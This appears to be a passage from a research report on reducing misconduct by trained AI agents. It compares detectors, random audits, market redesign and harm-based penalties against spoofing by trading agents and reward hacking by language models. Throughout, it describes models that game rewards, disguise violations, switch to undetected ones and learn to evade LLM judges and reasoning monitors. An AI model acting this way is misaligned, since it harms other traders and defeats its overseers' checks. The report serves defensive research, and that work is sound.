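The number of answers a developer needs to check depends on how rare the misconduct is. Ten answers from each of Zhou and Tao's runs would have been enough to distinguish the runs with heavy hacking from the others more than 99% of the time. Ruling out rare misconduct takes far more answers. If a developer checks 128 and finds no hacks, the true rate could still be as high as 2.3% (at 95% confidence), and ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean answers. The developer also has to check every trained model separately,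 because changing only the seed turned a run with few hacks into one in which almost every answer was a hack.

People can notice problems that no test covers, but their time is expensive. Zhou and Tao read 90 failed answers from the runs with few hacks and judged 88 to be genuine but mistaken attempts. Such judgements are harder when misconduct depends on intent. *Misalignment classifiers* points out that the same wrong answer could be deception from one model and a mistake from another. Regulators have the same difficulty when they judge the intent behind a cancelled order.

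The most useful independent check on a trading agent is probably other traders' losses. A simulator can easily record those losses and rerun the same market without the agent for comparison. In a real market, someone would have to estimate what the other traders would have lost without the agent.

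## Mitigations: better detectors, fewer opportunities and penalties for harm

A penalty leads to evasion if misconduct earns more reward than honesty, the detector has gaps and the agent can find one. Removing any one of these conditions would prevent evasion. Few measures remove a condition completely, though, and some stop an agent from disguising a violation but not from switching to a different one.

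### Closing the detector's gaps

When a detector misses a violation, the developer can add the case to the training data and retrain. Wang also suggests predicting how manipulators might adapt and training the detector on those predictions in advance. This mainly helps against disguise. The generator that Wang and Wellman used to make such predictions only rewrites spoofing orders, so it would never produce an example of pushing a closing price.

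A second detector can catch violations that the first misses. If each misses 10% of violations and their errors are unrelated, together they miss only 1%. But false alarms also add up, so two detectors that each flag 5% of honest behaviour would together flag almost 10%. Unrelated errors are also hard to achieve. Wong and colleagues found that a model trained against one LLM judge also fooled three others. Even detectors that examine different things may catch the same cases. *Linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking* describes a probe that recognised hacks almost perfectly but was hardly any use, because the model was just copying a value from the prompt, which a simple text search could find.

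Closing one gap in detection can also cause displacement by leading the agent to exploit another. In the four-strategy example, a penalty weight of 5 led the agent to disguise its misconduct. Suppose the developer adds a detector that catches half of the disguised misconduct, independently of the first detector, but none of the novel violations. The chance of detecting the disguised misconduct rises from 10% to 55%, and its reward falls from 2.50 to 0.25. The novel violation is still worth 1.95, compared with 1 for honest trading, so the agent switches to it.

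Penalties sometimes have wider benefits. When Fel and colleagues suppressed reward hacking in one task, the effect extended to another task. They also tried penalising a model for relying on an unwanted concept rather than for expressing it. For example, a program that screens job applications may recognise an applicant's gender as long as its decision does not depend on it. This penalty reduced sycophancy in models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, but the developer has to name the unwanted concept in advance.

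#### Searching for unknown violations

Some methods look for misconduct that nobody has described yet. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang et al., 2026) introduces one called TRACE, which is based on the idea that cheating usually takes less reasoning than honest work. It measures a model's expected reward after only part of its reasoning, which is high early on if the model has found a shortcut. In mathematics, TRACE did over 65% better than the strongest LLM judge of the model's reasoning. It can also discover unknown loopholes during training.

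Zhou and Tao used a similar idea in two of their detectors, and some models learned to evade those detectors by starting with filler. A developer who wants TRACE to keep finding new hacks should therefore be wary of penalising its score.

Another approach is to look for any habit that becomes more common during training. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations down into features that people can often interpret. The reward included 0.02 for each message, so an agent unsurprisingly sent duplicates. It also started writing duplicate diary entries, which earned nothing. The researchers noticed this while checking features by hand. Somebody would still have to decide whether such a habit was a violation.

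In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues doubt that searching for hacks by hand will keep up, because their agents found hacks that were harder to detect as training scaled up. A language model can do some of the searching, and the one they used was weaker than the model it monitored. EleutherAI wants to test whether "canaries", problems that are deliberately easy to hack, reveal when a model has started hacking.

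### Making the gaps harder to learn

A gap in a detector does less damage if the agent never learns that it exists. Screening and strong KL regularisation can help prevent the agent from learning about it by changing how the model trains. Keeping a detector secret helps against human manipulators but does little against an agent in training, because the reward reveals the verdicts of any detector that isn't held out of training.

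The developer could instead make the penalty unpredictable. The idea goes back at least to the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1830 that civil service candidates would study every topic if they could not predict which ones the examiners would test. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) uses a model of an employer and an employee to work out when unpredictability succeeds.

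1. The employee has two tasks, and the employer wants a balance of effort on both.
2. One task is easier for the employee, but the employer does not know which.
3. If the employer pays the same rate for both tasks, the employee does only the easier one. Paying more for the harder task would correct this, but employees who find that task easier would choose the same contract and do nothing else. Ederer and colleagues prove that no menu of contracts with fixed rates gets both kinds of employee to work on both tasks.
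4. The employer announces that a coin flip will decide which task earns more, and the employee chooses how to work before the flip.
5. An employee who does only the easier task now risks low pay. One who dislikes risk will put some effort into the other task as insurance.

In the simplest version, the employer pays for only one of the tasks, at a rate *β*. If the harder task costs *c* times as much effort as the easier one, an employee who works on both chooses

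effort on easier task − effort on harder task = ln(*c*) ÷ (*rβ*)

where *r* measures how much the employee dislikes risk. Take *c* = 1.2 and *β* = 1. With *r* = 10, the employee puts 0.22 units of effort into the easier task and 0.20 into the harder one. With *r* = 1 the split is 0.31 to 0.12, and below about 0.4 the employee ignores the harder task.

A standard reinforcement-learning agent maximises its average reward, which corresponds to *r* = 0. If the developer flips a coin to choose between two detectors, the agent responds as it would to the average of their penalties. The model therefore gives no reason to expect random switching to prevent disguise or displacement. A developer could train the agent to dislike risk, but this would also discourage honest trades with uncertain outcomes. Employers who use randomness also have to pay more, because people who dislike risk want higher pay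 to accept it. Ederer and colleagues show that an employer who knows which task is easier should use fixed rates.

#### Random audits

Random audits can work even on an agent that is indifferent to risk, if the auditor catches violations the detector misses. Suppose reviewers examine a random 5% of episodes in the four-strategy example and recognise every violation in them. A penalty of 100 for each violation found lowers the average reward for any misconduct by 5. The known misconduct is then worth 0, the disguise −2 and the novel violation −3, while honest trading is still worth 1. Disguise and displacement both fail because they don't reduce the chance of being caught. Audits don't deter violations that the reviewers would not recognise.

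Rare, heavy penalties may work poorly with some training methods. GRPO, for example, usually scores each answer by subtracting its group's average reward from its own reward, then dividing by the spread of rewards in the group. A group of eight answers might contain four violations worth 5 and four honest answers worth 1. If the audit covers none of the violations, which has an 81% chance of happening, each violation scores +1 and each honest answer −1.

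If the audit catches one violation, the penalty of 100 widens the spread so much that the caught answer scores only −2.6, while the other three violations still score about +0.4 each. On average, training reinforces the violations. A larger penalty would barely change this, because it would widen the spread further. The developer would have to audit more often or stop dividing by the spread.

### Making spoofing unprofitable

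Gaps in the detector matter much less if misconduct brings no extra reward. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How to Tackle Spoofing Through Market Design* (2024) says that spoofing is hard to detect among so many lawful order cancellations, hard to prove and hard to discourage. These problems are a reason to redesign the market.

One proposal is to charge traders for cancelling orders. Wang, Vorobeychik and Wellman (2018), in *A Cloaking Mechanism to Mitigate Market Manipulation*, report objections that such fees could discourage traders who make it easier for others to buy and sell, and slow a market's recovery from a crash. Lawful traders would pay most of the fees, since 95% of limit orders on NASDAQ are cancelled.

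#### Hiding part of the order book

Wang, Vorobeychik and Wellman propose hiding the *K* best prices on each side of the order book. Suppose the three best bids are $10.00, $9.99 and $9.98. With *K* = 1, traders see only bids of $9.99 and below. A spoofer needs other traders to see its fake orders, so it places them at $9.98, just behind the first visible bid. If no prices were hidden, it could place them at $9.99, closer to the best price.

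They tested this in a simulated market with 64 ordinary traders and one potential spoofer. The ordinary traders could learn from the order book or ignore it, and the potential spoofer could spoof or trade without fake orders. They looked for equilibria, combinations of strategies in which nobody gains by switching. Hiding prices made spoofing less common in most settings and eliminated it in some.

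Hiding price levels also takes information away from honest traders. Learning from the order book usually remained worthwhile when the exchange hid one or two levels, but hiding four could lead far fewer traders to do so. In markets with small or moderate changes in the stock's underlying value, ordinary traders were better off overall with one or two hidden levels than with a fully visible book. In markets with large changes, hiding even one level did more harm than good.

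A spoofer can try to uncover the hidden prices by submitting small orders at higher and higher prices. In the markets where hiding helped, a spoofer that raised the price one tick at a time needed 5 to 19 attempts at each step before probing increased its profit. Wang, Vorobeychik and Wellman conclude that the effort and risk exceed the gains. However, with jumps of eight ticks, one to three attempts were enough in some settings. An agent that learned to probe efficiently might recover part of the profit, though its probes could be filled by accident or attract attention.

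Traders can also protect themselves. Wang describes a strategy that leaves out some orders when learning from the order book. Traders who use it are harder for spoofers to fool, and it remains competitive when nobody is spoofing.

#### Periodic auctions

Most exchanges match orders continuously, but an exchange can instead collect them for a short time and execute them all at once. In *The Spoofing Resistance of Frequent Call Markets*, Liu, Polukarov and colleagues (2022) compared the two methods in simulation. The table gives their results for a market with 200 traders. Profits include the value of the trader's final holdings.

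| Market | Spoofer's profit | Other traders' profit without spoofing | Other traders' profit with spoofing | Fake orders that traded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous | 6,664 | 6,420 | 6,049 | 3 |
| Auction at fixed intervals | −20,796 | 6,417 | 6,739 | 1,457 |
| Auction at random intervals | −22,267 | – | 6,874 | 1,667 |

In the auctions, the spoofer could not see new prices until the next round, so it left fake orders in place after they had become dangerous. When traders could choose whether to spoof, they spoofed 29% of the time in the continuous market and never in the auctions with fixed intervals.

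The auctions discourage spoofing more than they limit its damage. Spoofing reduced market efficiency, the share of possible gains from trade that traders achieve, from 0.68 to 0.50 in the continuous market and from 0.77 to 0.60 in the fixed auctions. An agent trained for profit should learn to avoid the losses from spoofing in auctions, but it might also find a form of spoofing better suited to them. Liu and colleagues tested only a strategy that places its fake orders one tick behind the best bid.

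Auctions also create new opportunities. Mastrolia and Xu (2024) show in *Clearing time randomization and transaction fees for auction market design* that a trader can gain by waiting until the last moment, when the auction has revealed the most information. They propose random closing times and fees that rise the later a trader arrives. HackerNoon's *How Strategic Traders Disrupt Auction Efficiency*, which reprints their text, notes that some exchanges already randomise closing times. The London Stock Exchange, for example, adds a random period of up to 30 seconds to its opening and closing auctions.

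Some evidence from real markets indicates that this works. *Does Random Auction Ending Curb Stock Price Manipulation?* (2023) studied three stock markets that introduced random auction endings and found that abrupt price movements at the end became less likely. That suggests a lower risk of manipulation, although such movements can have other causes.

Replacing all continuous trading with frequent auctions would be a much larger change. Wah, Hurd and Wellman (2015), in *Strategic Market Choice*, say it is unclear how these auctions would become widely adopted, and ask whether traders would choose to use them.

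#### Restricting the agent

A developer cannot redesign an exchange, but can restrict what its own agent does there. Liu and colleagues found that spoofers in a continuous market could lose heavily if they were slow to cancel their orders. A developer could therefore make the agent leave every order in place for a minimum time. This rule is less drastic than banning cancellations and applies to every form of spoofing, including forms the detector misses. However, it would also slow the agent in withdrawing genuine orders when prices moved, which could be costly in a market like NASDAQ, where the median order lasts less than a second.

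None of these measures stops manipulation that works without fake orders. An agent could still make profitable round trips, move an index to profit from options, or post false information about a stock. Hidden prices might make some of these harder, but nobody designed them for that purpose.

In language-model training, the equivalent is to remove the loophole, for instance by preventing the model from changing its tests. Complicated tasks may have too many loopholes to remove, so EleutherAI wants to find out how much it helps to remove only the easy ones. A developer can also make honest work earn more reward, as Wong and colleagues did by including easier problems.

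### Penalising harm

A developer who can measure the harm an agent causes could penalise that harm instead of the agent's resemblance to past misconduct. Suppose the four strategies cause harms of 4, 2.5, 1.5 and 0 to other traders, and the agent's reward is its gain minus *w* times the harm.

| Strategy | Gain | Harm | *w* = 0.5 | *w* = 0.9 | *w* = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known misconduct | 5 | 4 | 3.00 | 1.40 | 0.60 |
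| Disguised misconduct | 3 | 2.5 | 1.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Novel violation | 2 | 1.5 | 1.25 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Honest trading | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A violation leaves the agent worse off than honest trading when *w* exceeds the violation's extra gain divided by its harm. This threshold is 4 ÷ 4 = 1 for the known misconduct, 2 ÷ 2.5 = 0.8 for the disguise and 1 ÷ 1.5 ≈ 0.67 for the novel violation. Honest trading is therefore the best strategy once *w* exceeds 1, whereas the penalty based on detection had to exceed 100. The agent also has no reason to disguise its misconduct or switch to the novel violation as *w* rises towards 1, because a new form of misconduct lowers the penalty only if it does less harm.

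But an estimate of harm is also a proxy, and it can have its own gaps. Suppose the developer measures a harm of only 0.1 because most victims of the novel violation trade in another market, as can happen when someone manipulates a benchmark. At *w* = 1.1, the novel violation is then worth 1.89, and the agent prefers it to honest trading until *w* exceeds 10.

Losses are also not always evidence of wrongdoing. In Byrd's simulation, the traders who followed the order book lost about $1,650 a day even alongside the fixed honest strategy. To measure harm, the developer has to know how much they would have lost without the misconduct. Wang, Vorobeychik and Wellman worked this out by running each simulated market twice, once with the fake orders and once without. The same traders arrived at the same times with the same information, so only the fake orders could explain the difference between the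 two runs.

They knew which orders were fake. A developer without that knowledge would have to remove the whole agent from the second run, which would count fair competition as harm, such as when a market maker takes business from its rivals by offering better prices.

A real market cannot be rerun to answer Wang's question, "What would happen if the spoof orders are not placed?" Trading records alone don't show how other traders would have behaved, so the developer would need a model of their behaviour, and the agent could learn to exploit the model's mistakes. The developer could instead apply the penalty only in a simulator, but the agent would then learn not to harm simulated traders, and real ones might react differently.

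Penalising harm in training also means that measured harm is no longer an independent check on the agent. The developer could penalise other traders' losses in some simulated markets and keep other markets for testing, preferably with different kinds of trader. Byrd recorded other traders' losses but did not train the agent on them, so that experiment did not test how well such a penalty would work.

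### Broad standards and lists of forbidden patterns

Lawmakers also have to choose between listing forbidden patterns and banning harmful results. A list is easier to follow and enforce, but a new scheme may fall outside it. Broad bans covered both Coscia's high-speed spoofing and Avalon's options scheme.

Ederer and colleagues cite legal scholars who argue that vague tax rules are harder to game, and that vague terms encourage people to honour the spirit of a contract. Their own model suggests that this is because people who dislike risk and cannot predict how a court will rule have a reason to avoid doubtful cases.

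The drawback is that some people will avoid lawful behaviour too. *The Evolution of Spoofing Enforcement and Avoidance* (2022) advises traders on how to avoid activity that "may constitute or appear to be spoofing", partly because a charge alone can seriously damage a firm's reputation.

In training, the closest equivalent to a broad standard is an LLM judge with a general description of misconduct. Such a judge can, in principle, recognise both disguised and novel violations. But in Wong and colleagues' coding task, the model learned to evade a judge of this kind, and a probe trained on the specific hack worked much better. This is evidence for using narrow detectors against known violations, but the experiment did not test whether either type of detector prevents displacement.

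A vague standard also deters an agent less than it deters a person, because the agent receives thousands of verdicts from the same judge. A developer could combine the two approaches by running a narrow detector on every episode and having people apply a broad standard to a random sample. The broad standard would cover violations that the detector was not designed to find, without giving the agent feedback on every attempt.

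### The measures compared

| Measure | Premise attacked | Protection against disguise and displacement | Evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining on new cases | The detector has gaps | Disguise; displacement only once someone finds the new violation | Experiments with simulated spoofing, online manipulation and coding models | New labelled examples in every round |
| Several detectors | The detector has gaps | Disguise, if their errors differ | Mixed; LLM judges tended to fail together | More false alarms |
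| Searching for unknown violations | The detector has gaps | Both | Early results in language models | Human review |
| Choosing detectors at random | The agent can find a gap | Neither, if the agent is indifferent to risk | Economic theory about people | Discourages risky honest behaviour if the agent dislikes risk |
| Random audits | The detector has gaps | Both, if reviewers recognise the violation | Mainly arithmetic | Reviewers' time and a weak training signal |
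| Hidden order book | Misconduct pays | Disguised spoofing, but not other violations | Simulations | Less information for honest traders |
| Periodic auctions | Misconduct pays | Disguised spoofing, but not other violations | Simulations, and indirect market evidence for random endings | A major change to how exchanges work |
| Minimum time before cancelling | Misconduct pays | Disguised spoofing, but not other violations | Simulations of slow spoofers | Slower reactions to price changes |
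| Penalty for harm | Misconduct pays | Both, if the developer measures the harm correctly | Arithmetic | A counterfactual, and the loss of an independent check |
| Broad standard | The detector has gaps | Both, in principle | Legal cases; weak results from a general LLM judge | Discourages some lawful behaviour |
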